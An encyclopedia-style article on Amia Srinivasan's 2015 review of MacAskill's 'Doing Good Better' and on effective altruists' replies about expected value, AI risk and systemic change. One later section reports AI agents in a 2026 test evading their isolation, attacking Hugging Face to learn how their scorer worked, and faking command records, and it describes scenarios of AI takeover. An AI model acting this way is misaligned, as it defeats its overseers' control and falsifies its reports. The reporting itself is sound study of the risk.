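# Amia Srinivasan's "Stop the Robot Apocalypse" and the effective altruists' replies

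## Srinivasan, "Doing Good Better" and effective altruism's turn to AI in 2015

*Stop the Robot Apocalypse* is an essay by the philosopher Amia Srinivasan on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the most effective ways to help others. It appeared in the *London Review of Books* on 24 September 2015 (vol. 37, no. 18) as a review of *Doing Good Better*, a popular introduction to the movement by one of its founders, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill. Srinivasan argued that the movement's calculations work for well-measured aid programmes but are of little use on harder political questions, where people can also use them to reach whatever answer they hoped for. Her main example was the effective altruists who put the danger of a runaway artificial intelligence ahead of malaria. She also argued that the movement fails to address the causes of global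 misery and that its moral theory misdescribes what people owe to those close to them.

Srinivasan works on epistemology (the theory of knowledge) and on political and feminist philosophy. Outside universities she is best known for *The Right to Sex* (2021), a collection of essays. She has held the Chichele chair of Social and Political Theory at All Souls College, Oxford, since January 2020, well after she wrote the review. She had finished her Oxford doctorate in 2014, and University College London appointed her to a lectureship in philosophy in 2015. She was 30 when she wrote the review, and MacAskill, whose training was similar, was a 28-year-old lecturer at Oxford. Srinivasan reports that halfway through his book she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households in Kenya and Uganda.

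### How "Doing Good Better" counts

In *Moral Renegades*, another review of the book, Simpson summarizes MacAskill's advice as a few questions: how many people would an option benefit, and by how much? How likely is it to succeed? What would happen if you did something else instead? Are other people already working on the problem?

The unit for "how much" is the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY: one year of life in full health. A year of illness or disability counts for less than one, and patients' ratings of their own lives supply the weights. In the figures that Srinivasan takes from the book, a year with AIDS counts as 0.5 without antiretroviral drugs and 0.9 with them, and a year of blindness counts as 0.4. Suppose a 40-year-old AIDS patient would live five more years untreated. The drugs improve each of those years by 0.4 and give her another five years at 0.9:

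(0.4 × 5) + (0.9 × 5) = 6.5 QALYs

Curing a blind 20-year-old who will live to 70 adds 0.6 QALYs a year for fifty years, or 30 in total. If you can pay for only one treatment, you should therefore treat the blind patient. Srinivasan accepts the multiplication but doubts the weights. Dialysis patients rate their lives at 0.56, while people who don't need dialysis guess 0.39. Dialysis may be more bearable than other people imagine, or the patients may have forgotten how much better their lives were before.

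The next idea is marginal value, the good that one more unit of something does, such as one more doctor or one more pound. Britain's many doctors save many lives between them, but they already cover most of the life-saving work, so one more doctor adds little. MacAskill estimated that an extra doctor in a very poor country adds about a hundred times as much.

MacAskill then applies counterfactual reasoning to an ambitious medical student's choice of career. This kind of reasoning judges an act by comparing what happens with what would have happened without it. Suppose a doctor in a poor country saves 300 lives over a 40-year career, or 10,950 QALYs at 36.5 per life. If she had stayed at home, someone else would probably have taken the job and saved most of the same people. If that substitute would have saved 250 (an invented figure, for illustration), her own contribution is 50. A financier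 who gives $50,000 a year for 40 years to the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies insecticide-treated bed nets, donates $2 million in total. The book put the cost of saving a life this way at $3,400, so the money saves about 588 people, which Srinivasan rounds to 580, who would otherwise have died. Effective altruists call this career plan "earning to give".

The cost of saving a life has risen since then. MacAskill puts it at $5,100 in *Updated References & Errata*, his notes to the tenth-anniversary edition. At that cost, the same $2 million saves about 390 people. This is still more than the doctor's 300, but the gap is much smaller, so the financier's advantage now depends more on the assumption that somebody else would have filled the doctor's post.

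MacAskill had already weakened an assumption of that kind by the time Srinivasan wrote. He used to argue that the harm a bank does should not count against a banker who gives his salary away, because another banker would have done the same harm. Srinivasan notes that he and his colleagues later backed away from this, partly because there is good economic reason to think that someone who enters banking increases the total number of bankers. She raises the point about harmful jobs, but it could also apply to useful ones. If an extra volunteer increases the number of doctors in poor countries, that volunteer can be credited with more of those 300 lives.

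Some of the book's empirical claims were also too strong. Srinivasan lists deworming among its pleasing surprises, since it seemed to help Kenyan pupils more than extra textbooks or teachers did. MacAskill has since conceded that he should have been clearer about how uncertain the benefits are. He thinks there is better evidence that deworming raises later earnings than that it improves school attendance, and he supports it largely because the pills are so cheap.

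The book judges gambles by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. MacAskill's example is a student of philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford who wants to become an MP. About one in thirty of the politically ambitious students on that course had become MPs. Using a rough estimate of the resources an MP controls, he valued her attempt at £8 million, which implies that success would be worth about £240 million. The anniversary notes revise the calculation to 0.02 × £296 million, or £5.92 million. MacAskill thinks she is right to try, even though she will most likely never reach Parliament. Simpson calls the inputs "guesstimations", and reports MacAskill's defence that a rough estimate is a better guide than picking a career at random.

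Srinivasan traces all this to utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone equally. Effective altruism clearly resembles utilitarianism, but effective altruists usually answer that their project is narrower, and that a person can take its advice about charity without believing that morality is only about maximising well-being.

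### From bed nets to AI

By 2015 the movement had several institutions. MacAskill and his friend Toby Ord had started Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge at least 10 per cent of their future income to charity, and by the time of the review they had pledged more than $400 million. In 2011 MacAskill set up 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice. The Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford was the parent of both organisations. In the United States two hedge-fund analysts had founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities. GiveWell ran the Open Philanthropy Project with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Srinivasan also mentions Animal Charity Evaluators and The Life You Can Save, which the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer founded.

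Concern about AI had its own institutions, which were close to effective altruism. Nick Bostrom, who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had popularised the idea of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's potential. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later, and Bostrom's estimate of their number is so large that almost any reduction in the risk looks cost-effective. In California, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on the mathematics of keeping smarter-than-human AI systems safe. MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) attributes the link between the two camps to a shared habit of choosing problems that are important, tractable and neglected. Some people also worked with both camps. MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, left in June 2015 to work for the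 Open Philanthropy Project, and Ord had been writing papers with Bostrom's colleagues since before he founded Giving What We Can.

The main changes for AI risk research in 2014 and 2015 were more money and greater respectability. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented beneath Slate Star Codex's *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015), credited the reception of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, and the public support of Bill Gates, Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Open Philanthropy Project had put $1 million into a programme of AI grants that Musk was also funding, much less than the $25 million it had given GiveDirectly the week before Shulman wrote. It also ranked AI below biosecurity on its list of catastrophic risks. Srinivasan names three big private donors to research on existential risk, all from the technology industry: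 Musk, Peter Thiel of PayPal and Jaan Tallinn of Skype. She finds the attraction easy to explain, since anyone would like to hear that their own line of work is overwhelmingly important to humanity.

Srinivasan illustrated this with a conference, Effective Altruism Global, which met at Google's Quad Campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August 2015. Melbourne and Oxford had sister meetings that summer. Musk, Bostrom and Russell sat on a panel about AI with Nate Soares of MIRI and the researcher Daniel Dewey. For her account of the weekend, Srinivasan relied on *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), which the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote for Vox that August after attending.

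Matthews sympathised with the movement but was worried about it. He credited it with saving lives and taking factory farming seriously. But he thought that a movement that had begun with global poverty was becoming a way of funding computer science to head off an AI apocalypse, because computer scientists had persuaded each other that computer science was the best way to save the world. Several people at the conference told him that poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. A longer extract printed by Boing Boing (2015) includes the arithmetic behind that remark, which starts from the 108 billion people who have lived so far. If humanity lasts another 50 million years on current trends, the total will be about 3 quadrillion, and everyone up to 2015 will make up 0.0036 per cent of it. The division is correct, but the premises are contentious.

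Srinivasan follows Matthews closely but makes one important mistake. He had written about research to forestall a catastrophe, whereas she writes that the movement's favoured solution is "to invest more money in AI research" and that the movement's logic ends in spending more on computers. MIRI and its allies wanted money for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems rather than make them more capable. A reader who knew the subject only from her essay could easily miss the difference.

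It is also doubtful how far AI dominated the weekend. Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, did not attend, but he counted about thirty events in the programme, of which one was explicitly about AI and two more were about existential risk in general. He also looked at a survey of 813 effective altruists, in which 77 had given to MIRI and 211 to the Against Malaria Foundation. AI ranked fifth among ten causes, and global poverty ranked first. If anything, the survey exaggerated the interest in AI, because websites concerned with AI had done the most to publicise it. He estimated that the world spent around $50 billion a year on global poverty and less than $5 million on AI risk. He suggested that, with spending so unequal, giving AI an equal hearing is enough to make it look dominant.

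The figures are good evidence of where people's money went, but weaker evidence of what Matthews heard, since a programme doesn't include informal conversations. One attendee, commenting on an effective altruist's rebuttal called *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, confirmed encountering the same style of argument at the event. A commenter on Alexander's post made the better objection that "taking over" describes a direction, so a cause can be taking over while it is still small. Alexander replied that he suspected AI's share was falling, but admitted that he couldn't show it with a single year of survey data.

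Later events favour Matthews on the movement's direction. MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism* lists among the movement's achievements for 2016 both bed nets for 6.5 million children and its part in making technical AI safety a mainstream area of machine learning research. The staff of 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill founded, describe a similar shift in *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, from global health to factory farming and then to future generations and existential risks.

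Very little of this is in *Doing Good Better*. Shulman lists global catastrophic risks as one of its topics, alongside poverty and animal welfare. MacAskill's published notes and corrections on the pages that compare causes cover American poverty, migration, factory farming and climate change, but not AI. That is not conclusive, because a passing remark needs no note. But Simpson describes the book at length without mentioning AI risk, and Srinivasan, who quotes MacAskill freely on other matters, quotes nothing from him about it. The passage that gave her essay its title is therefore a criticism of the movement far more than of the book.

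Srinivasan connects the book to the turn to AI through their shared method, and she has a point. When MacAskill tells the Oxford student to stand for Parliament, he multiplies a small chance by a large payoff. The case for preventing extinction, in the version Srinivasan attacks, does the same with a far smaller chance and a far larger payoff. But the student's odds of one in thirty came from counting people who had already tried, and no similar count was possible for preventing an AI catastrophe.

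## The dispute over expected value and AI risk

Srinivasan makes three claims about AI that are easily confused, though a reader could accept any one and reject the other two. First, she thinks that the more uncertain the figures are, the less a calculation adds to common sense. Second, she thinks that in these calculations vast stakes let a minute chance of preventing extinction outweigh help for people who are alive now. Third, she thinks that the method can give its users exactly the conclusions they want, as when people who made their money in technology conclude that technology is the most important cause.

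The claim about uncertain figures is too broad. Rough numbers can settle a question when even large errors in them wouldn't change the answer, and Scott Alexander had given an example six weeks earlier in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). Comparing medicine with earning to give, 80,000 Hours estimated that a typical doctor saves 4 QALYs a year by treating patients, while a tenth of her $150,000 salary, given to the best charities, saves 300. The estimate of 4 could be fifty times too low and the donation would still do more good. The margin is narrower on MacAskill's figures, but even at his newer cost of saving a life, they could be off by a factor of about 27 without changing the answer. With AI, the plausible errors may well be big enough to reverse it.

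### The sum with 10^52 lives

Srinivasan takes her example from Bostrom, who estimated that 10^52 people could live in the future if humanity learns to travel between stars and to run human minds on computers. Suppose that this estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and that somebody can reduce the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-20. The expected gain is:

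10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives

This is 10^21 times a billion lives. Srinivasan writes "a hundred billion times", or 10^11, which is too small by a factor of ten billion. The error comes from Bostrom's 2013 paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", and Matthews had already quoted the phrase in Vox. Correcting it makes the result more lopsided, so her point stands. The error also gives some support to her doubts about calculation, because people probably weren't persuaded by the arithmetic if the result can be wrong by a factor of ten billion without changing anyone's mind.

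People did argue this way at the 2015 conference. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), a blog post that reprints part of Matthews's article, includes the reply he commonly heard there, that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing AI risk outweighs global poverty because 10^52 people are at stake. Matthews objected that nobody could tell whether a $1,000 donation to MIRI cuts the risk by 10^-17, which would make it a brilliant gift, or by about 10^-66, which would make it worthless.

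Alexander answered that we can tell, because nothing anyone seriously considers is as unlikely as 10^-66. To show how small that number is, he imagined a researcher about to switch on a dangerous AI when, in the same second, a tornado picks him up, a meteorite hits him and a terrorist bomb kills him. A presidential election between Trump and Sanders has also just ended in a tie, and the researcher turns out to have won the lottery twice in a row. Alexander put the odds of all this at 10^-65, ten times Matthews's lower figure.

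A $1,000 gift of bed nets saves about 0.3 of a life at the book's cost per life saved. If 10^50 lives are at stake after the 1 per cent discount, the same gift to AI safety research saves more lives in expectation as long as its chance of success is above roughly 3 × 10^-51. Nobody has grounds for assigning a probability that low, so if you accept the stake, no believable doubt about the charity would make bed nets the better gift.

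But Alexander's reply covers only the chance that a donation works. A commenter on *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* raised the possibility that the research might speed up the disaster instead. The expected value therefore depends on the chance of helping minus the chance of harming, and the difference between two ordinary probabilities can be arbitrarily close to zero, or negative. Multiplying that difference by 10^52 gives an enormous number with an unknown sign. Alexander himself doesn't fully act on the calculation. He gave less than a third of his donations to existential risk and said that he couldn't justify this, calling it a "sanity-preserving exception".

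### The case without minute probabilities

The more important reply was that the case for AI safety research doesn't need this reasoning. Ryan Carey, who wrote the response to Matthews, pointed out that MIRI had rejected it years before. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had invented "Pascal's Mugging", in which a stranger with no credibility promises an astronomical reward in return for money. He meant it as an unsolved puzzle about expected value, not as advice to pay. Carey borrowed a comparison with politics from Rob Wiblin, a speaker at the conference. A volunteer in an American presidential campaign has between a one in 100,000 and a one in 10 million chance of swinging the result, and no one dismisses volunteering because a small chance of a large benefit can't count.

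The comparison is a good argument against rejecting all long shots, but it doesn't help estimate the odds for AI. Wiblin could estimate the volunteer's chances from vote totals and the number of campaigners. Carey also argued that people who are deeply uncertain should put their guesses nearer to 50 per cent than to 10^-15. That is reasonable when the question is whether advanced AI is dangerous, but much less so when the question is whether one more donation will prevent the danger. A commenter made roughly this objection. When another commenter asked for evidence that anybody could change the outcome, Carey listed some theoretical results, millions in donations, a popular book and meetings with governments. He admitted that none of it yet showed how to build a safe AI.

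A hypothetical example shows how much depends on that second question. Suppose, counting only people now alive, that a $1 billion programme reduces the risk that all 8 billion of them will die.

| Cut in extinction risk | Lives saved in expectation | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.0025 percentage points | 200,000 | $5,000 |
| 0.0001 percentage points | 8,000 | $125,000 |

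With bed nets at $5,100 per life saved, the AI programme is much better value than bed nets in the top row and much worse in the bottom one. The top row is the kind of case the defenders wanted. It involves no interstellar travel, no uploaded minds and no probability smaller than one in 10,000, and the people saved are the "actual living people" whom Srinivasan accused effective altruists of neglecting. But the table also supports her complaint about uncertain figures. The answer flips when the assumed effect falls to a quarter of its starting value, and in 2015 nobody could have said which row was right. Bed nets have been tested in trials, but the AI programme's assumed effect, which decides the comparison, is somebody's judgement.

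### Future people and Thorstad's arithmetic

Few effective altruists would leave future people out completely. Carey describes a modest way to include them, taken from Yudkowsky, that gives each of the next dozen generations a tenth of the weight of people alive today. Together, those generations count for slightly more than the present one, but including them only lowers the cost in the bottom row from $125,000 to about $57,000.

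Anything more depends on how long humanity will last. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) criticizes the usual calculations. He grants that extra future lives are good and disputes only the numbers. He starts from an estimate that Bostrom presented as conservative, in which a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. That makes 10^16 lives, so cutting existential risk by 10^-8 saves 100 million of them in expectation.

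Thorstad objects that this tiny cut applies to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. If the risk in each century is r, humanity survives N centuries with probability (1 − r)^N. A billion years is ten million centuries, and for the chance of surviving them all to reach even 10^-8, r must be below about two in a million. Toby Ord puts the risk for this century at about one in six. The seemingly small reduction therefore requires the risk in every century to be about a hundred thousand times lower than Ord's estimate, including in millions of centuries that nobody alive can influence.

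Thorstad also objects that people who escape one catastrophe may die in the next. He reworks a published estimate that a $250 billion biosecurity programme would, on the most favourable assumptions, cost at most $5 per year of life saved. The cost rises to between $50 and $200 if the total risk from all causes is 20 per cent a century, and to between $250 and $1,000 if the programme protects only the present century. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. A further correction is that the population could fall well below Bostrom's billion on standard demographic models.

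The same reasoning applies to the bottom row of the table. Suppose that each later century holds ten billion lives and carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect four more, and the programme costs about $21,000 a life, which is still more than bed nets cost. With a 1 per cent risk, it can expect 99 more, and the cost drops to about $1,000. Thorstad concludes in *High risk, low reward* that believing humanity faces high risk generally makes reducing that risk less valuable. This is awkward for longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Many of them believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically important.

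They can escape by supposing that the danger is temporary, and that humanity will be permanently safer after the next century or two. Thorstad mostly sets this possibility aside in *Three mistakes*. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, quotes Nick Beckstead's remark that it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity's surviving a billion years. That seems right, and it greatly changes the result. If you give a safe future of 10^16 lives a one in a hundred chance, the programme in the bottom row saves 100 million lives in expectation, at $10 each. Thorstad's corrections are decisive only for someone who is very confident that the danger will continue. But the result now depends on a small chance of a gigantic future, which is the pattern Srinivasan found absurd.

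### Whether to ignore very small probabilities

Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean the view that a large enough payoff can make any probability worth pursuing, however small. Thorstad lists Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton among its opponents. They think that a rational person may treat a sufficiently small probability as zero, but it is hard to decide where to set the threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, which would rule out Wiblin's campaign volunteer. Any fixed threshold also causes problems when people act together. If a million people can each cut the chance of a disaster by one in a million, each may ignore their own contribution, and then nobody prevents the disaster.

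Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism in a 2022 paper, and Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown how hard it is to avoid. Suppose someone offers to swap a benefit you are sure to get for a 99.9 per cent chance of one a million times larger. You accept. They keep offering the same terms, and each swap looks as good as the last. After about 46,000 swaps you have a 10^-20 chance of something unimaginably good and will almost certainly get nothing. To avoid this, you must either refuse a swap that looks just like the one before it or deny that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next.

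Srinivasan states the conclusion and trusts her readers to reject it, but she doesn't propose a rule. Their rejection is a fair reason to suspect one of the premises, though it doesn't show which one. Ignoring probabilities below a threshold anywhere between one in 10 million and 10^-20 would rule out her example without affecting the campaign volunteer or any row of the table. Effective altruists can therefore reject fanaticism and still support AI safety research.

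### AI risk since 2015

In 2015 Srinivasan could fairly call an AI catastrophe hypothetical. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Two researchers from the independent evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had set up a message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files.

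A fault in the test made many of these agents' tasks impossible. Within hours they worked out how to generate the right answers, but wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked records of commands.

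This is good evidence that large numbers of AI agents can pursue a goal their makers didn't intend, by means they recognise as out of bounds, but it is not evidence that they want power. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The study also had limits. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits, OpenAI could remove confidential material, and the investigators relied heavily on AI tools that they said were often unreliable.

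Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, went further in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She judged that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover. She imagined agents hiding inside an AI company and gradually gaining control of its work. Some readers doubted that there was a plausible mechanism for a takeover so soon. For the next six months, she forecast only that agents would probably be able to establish such a hidden presence.

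Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its nonprofit board in September 2026, gave a starker warning in Toronto that November. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) reports him as saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and that many people would be reasonably likely to die in the transition or soon after. He put the risk for the next year at about 10 per cent (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also applied the warning to living people, telling the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room (Gibbs 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

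If Christiano is even roughly right, the probability of catastrophe is not tiny. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, the $1 billion programme matches bed nets by removing one part in 4,000 of that risk, but if the risk is 0.1 per cent, it has to remove one part in 40. However, a takeover need not kill everyone, and Christiano's 10 per cent is an expert's judgement, with no past takeovers to check it against. Nor does his estimate show how much extra funding would help. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises an interview in which Christiano said that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting humans control a superintelligence.

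### Who wants to believe it?

Estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on judgement, so it matters who makes them. You can check a trial of bed nets without trusting the person who ran it. If somebody estimates that $1 billion will cut extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points, you have to trust them much more, so Srinivasan's suspicion about motives becomes relevant. That suspicion can't show that the estimate is false, but it can be a reason to give the estimate less weight.

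Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied that the people around the Centre for Effective Altruism and GiveWell had begun with global poverty (and, at GiveWell, American education), that hardly any of them had a background in technology, and that they had come to worry about AI after years of argument. Other defenders complained that Srinivasan attacked motives instead of arguments and confused AI safety research with AI research in general. They added that Thiel, Tallinn and Musk were not AI researchers, and that people who fund new technology have more reason to be optimistic about it than to warn against it. Carey had already complained that critics dismissed computer scientists who worried about AI as self-serving and anyone else who did as uninformed.

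These are good answers to the charge that people invented the danger to flatter themselves, but they are less reassuring about the ties that later formed between effective altruists and AI companies. In 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and the project's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The project disclosed that Christiano and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, advised the project and shared a house with Karnofsky, whose fiancée was Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic. In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz, whose foundation funds much of effective altruism, also invested.

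These investments can't explain why anyone worried about AI in 2015, because the worry came first. They do make it tempting to believe that the right response to a dangerous technology is for careful people to build it. Srinivasan's confusion of safety research with AI research also looks less foolish, since some of the money meant for safety went to a company that builds AI.

The cause now supports academic careers as well. Weinberg (2026), in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives*, reports that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, has given $5.3 million for a research group at the London School of Economics that will focus on the effects of transformative AI. That is more than Alexander estimated the whole world was spending on AI risk each year in 2015. The gift weakens the old argument that the field is badly short of money, and with it the assumption that one more dollar will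 do unusual good there, though it doesn't show that the philosophers will find what their funder hopes.

80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says that events are now bearing out arguments that were once theoretical. The charity has ranked loss of control to AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, so it has a reputation to protect, and METR's findings are better evidence than the charity's judgment of its own record. But people's opinions don't always follow their interests. Patel reports that Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, wants the AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

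## The dispute over politics and personal morality

Srinivasan objects that MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* doesn't address such causes of global misery as international trade and finance, debt, imperialism, war and the exploitation of labour. The word "oppression" appears in it once. She thinks the movement's way of reasoning encourages these omissions, because asking what good one more pound or one more doctor will do means treating existing institutions as fixed. In her view, effective altruists also ask only what one person should do, not what a class or a state should do. She therefore calls the movement conservative, and says that it tries to understand power only to align itself with it.

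Philosophers call this the institutional critique, the objection that effective altruism wrongly neglects systemic change. Systemic change means changing laws, institutions or the economic order, rather than giving direct aid within them. That July, Robert Wiblin (2015), in *Effective altruists love systemic change*, had already called the objection the most widespread criticism of the movement and "bizarre on its face".

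Srinivasan's criticism is about where the movement's method leads people in practice. She concedes that its principles don't rule out even anti-capitalist revolution, and that its calculations could include justice or self-determination. Some effective altruists were already campaigning on factory farming and immigration. A radical could also earn to give, as Friedrich Engels did when he worked at a Manchester mill to support Karl Marx.

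### The MP and the revolutionary

MacAskill gives the example of an Oxford student who had a one in thirty chance of becoming an MP, and he valued her attempt at £8 million. Srinivasan asks how anyone would do the same calculation for a would-be anti-capitalist revolutionary. You would have to estimate the probability and value of a society unlike any we know, whose members might be very different from us. She doubts that people with less conventional ambitions would "get the same pass".

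The £8 million probably derives from an estimate by Paul Christiano (2014), in *An estimate of the expected influence of becoming a politician*, written for 80,000 Hours long before his warnings about AI takeover. He guessed that an able and determined graduate of the student's course could expect 1/300 of the influence held by MPs and ministers, who between them determine 1/16 of public spending:

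£720 billion × 1/16 × 1/300 = £150 million

He then divided by a number between 2 and 20, because political influence is harder to use than your own money, and got a range of £7.5 million to £75 million. The range estimates how much public money she might steer towards causes she supports, but it doesn't measure how much good that money would do. The 1/16 comes from multiplying four guesses of one half, and Christiano put the error in the whole estimate at a factor of ten or more.

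Even for the respectable ambition, the estimate therefore depends heavily on judgement. The final discount also depends on the politician's goals. Christiano thought she could lose three quarters of her influence if few colleagues shared them, because she would struggle to build coalitions. That is a sensible practical judgement, but it supports Srinivasan's suspicion that the method favours conventional politics.

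The revolutionary has a worse problem, because the model measures influence as a share of the existing budget and she wants to replace the system that sets it. Assuming a smaller probability of success wouldn't fix this, because nobody knows what value to multiply it by. But she can't avoid the problem by refusing to calculate. If she thinks the revolution is worth attempting, she has already judged that the new society would probably be better, and it is fair to ask how confident she is.

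### Todd, Alexander and systemic change

Benjamin Todd, the friendliest of the three main respondents, called the essay some of the most thoughtful criticism he had seen from outside the movement (Todd 2015, *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*). He proposed that you should try to change a system if the value of the changed system, multiplied by the probability that you would bring it about, is greater than the value of the next best thing you could do.

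He then offered four readings of Srinivasan's objection:

- Effective altruists don't notice how large V is, because they think only about what individuals can do.
- They find V × P too hard to calculate, and so they retreat to comfortable projects that leave the political system alone.
- V × P really is low, but people should push for change anyway, for reasons other than the consequences.
- V × P is low for each person acting alone, but a group that coordinated could do much better by changing the system.

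Todd rejected the charge of retreating to comfortable projects, since effective altruists back projects with a small chance of success, such as preventing extinction. This does not show that they accept such odds in politics, and he admitted that the movement was most likely biased towards the political status quo. He thought most effective altruists were simply unsure whether V was large, given the poor record of attempts to design new economic systems.

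The reading about coordination worried him most, and he was right to worry. His test uses one person's chance of success, so every member of a large group can apply it and reach the same answer, even when they would do more good by acting together. He could imagine a version of effective altruism in which people paid much more attention to coordination.

A commenter beneath his post objected that an estimate of V depends on some account of why poor people are poor, and that effective altruists hadn't taken the work of socialist, feminist and anti-racist scholars on that question seriously enough. If so, their estimates could be badly wrong even though the formula is fine. But Srinivasan doesn't give such an account either. Todd complained that saying "nationalism is a problem" is a long way from knowing what to do about it.

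Scott Alexander was more afraid that effective altruists would take Srinivasan's advice. In his Slate Star Codex post *Beware Systemic Change*, he contrasts struggles against nature with struggles between people. Nobody opposes healing the sick, but a campaign for a higher minimum wage has opponents, who can also raise money. If some effective altruists give $10 million to the Democrats and others give $10 million to the Republicans, neither party gains on the other, and $20 million that could have helped the sick has been spent.

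He wrote the argument as a dialogue. Alice objects that effective altruists tend to think alike, so most of their money would go to one side. Bob replies that they could all be wrong together, as many educated and well-meaning people were about the Soviet Union in the 1920s. Bob's main example is Engels, who helped cause revolutions in a dozen countries by supporting Marx. Bob thinks the net effect was mass murder with no lasting benefit.

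Srinivasan uses Engels to show that a radical can earn to give, and Alexander uses him to show why that should frighten us. But Engels is a poor example of political efforts cancelling out, because his plainly didn't. He is better evidence that political action can have enormous effects that its backers don't foresee. Even so, one disaster is weak evidence about the average effect of political action. The campaigns against slavery and for women's votes were systemic change too, and should be counted.

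Alexander later added a note saying that readers' comments had made him unsure of this part of the post. He still thought that politics would split the movement and put off recruits, but he accepted that other considerations might outweigh this. As evidence, he cited a recent effective altruist conference that had advertised vegetarian food and then added meat at the last moment, which led several people to threaten to leave the movement.

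### McMahan and the doctor in wartime

Jeff McMahan, an Oxford moral philosopher, accepts Srinivasan's description of effective altruism as individualistic but denies that this is a fault. In *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, McMahan (2016) argues that each of us has to choose based on how other people will actually behave. He is neither a community nor a state, so he can determine only his own actions. He could work for political reform, but he might then have a much lower chance of improving poor people's lives. He thinks some people should help directly while others work on institutions. He compares calling direct help self-indulgent to condemning a doctor who treats the victims of a war for not trying to remove its causes.

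This argument defends the doctor well, but it defends the movement less well. 80,000 Hours advises many people about their careers, so, unlike a single donor, it doesn't have to take their choices as given. Srinivasan also doesn't condemn direct aid, which she was paying for herself. She wanted philosophers to think about the causes of the war as well. McMahan agrees that they should, but he doesn't believe that effective altruism is stopping them.

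He also accuses the philosophical critics of derision and weak arguments. He objects to those who pause to reveal how much they have given to charity. This may be a dig at Srinivasan's parenthesis about GiveDirectly, although she doesn't give an amount. Her title is mocking, but he also treats her phrase "satisfyingly counterintuitive" as ridicule, even though she uses it to introduce findings about Fairtrade coffee and Spanish tomatoes that she reports without complaint.

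McMahan took the development economists much more seriously, and named Angus Deaton among the critics he found forceful. They argue that foreign charities can get in the way of governments that might do more good. They also argue that aid can help a dictator survive by reducing popular discontent, and can free up his money for soldiers and weapons by paying for services his government should provide. McMahan thinks the evidence for this is strong and that effective altruists shouldn't ignore it.

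This is close to Srinivasan's complaint, and it can be tested with evidence. It is also a problem for Alexander, whose character Bob ends the dialogue by retreating to bed nets as the safe choice. If aid affects who stays in power, bed nets aren't outside politics. In *Aid Scepticism and Effective Altruism*, MacAskill later replied to a similar argument by the philosopher Larry Temkin, saying that Temkin had little empirical support for the conclusions he wanted to draw. The economists' worry seems more serious for charities that take over whole public services than for those that hand out nets.

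### The letters in the "London Review"

Two readers questioned the evidence for particular aid programmes in the London Review of Books of 8 October 2015. One of them, Rajith Dissanayake, wrote that people were using bed nets to fish in lakes such as Tanganyika, where the nets caught everything and left little breeding stock. MacAskill replied in the journal's *Letters* (2015) of 5 November, citing a survey in which fewer than 1 per cent of nets were used for anything except preventing malaria. Giving Evidence (2021) describes what is probably the same study, which covered more than 25,000 nets in four countries. The survey is a good answer to the suggestion that the nets are going to waste, but it doesn't show that fishing with them is harmless, because misuse could be heavy around one lake even if the average across four countries is low.

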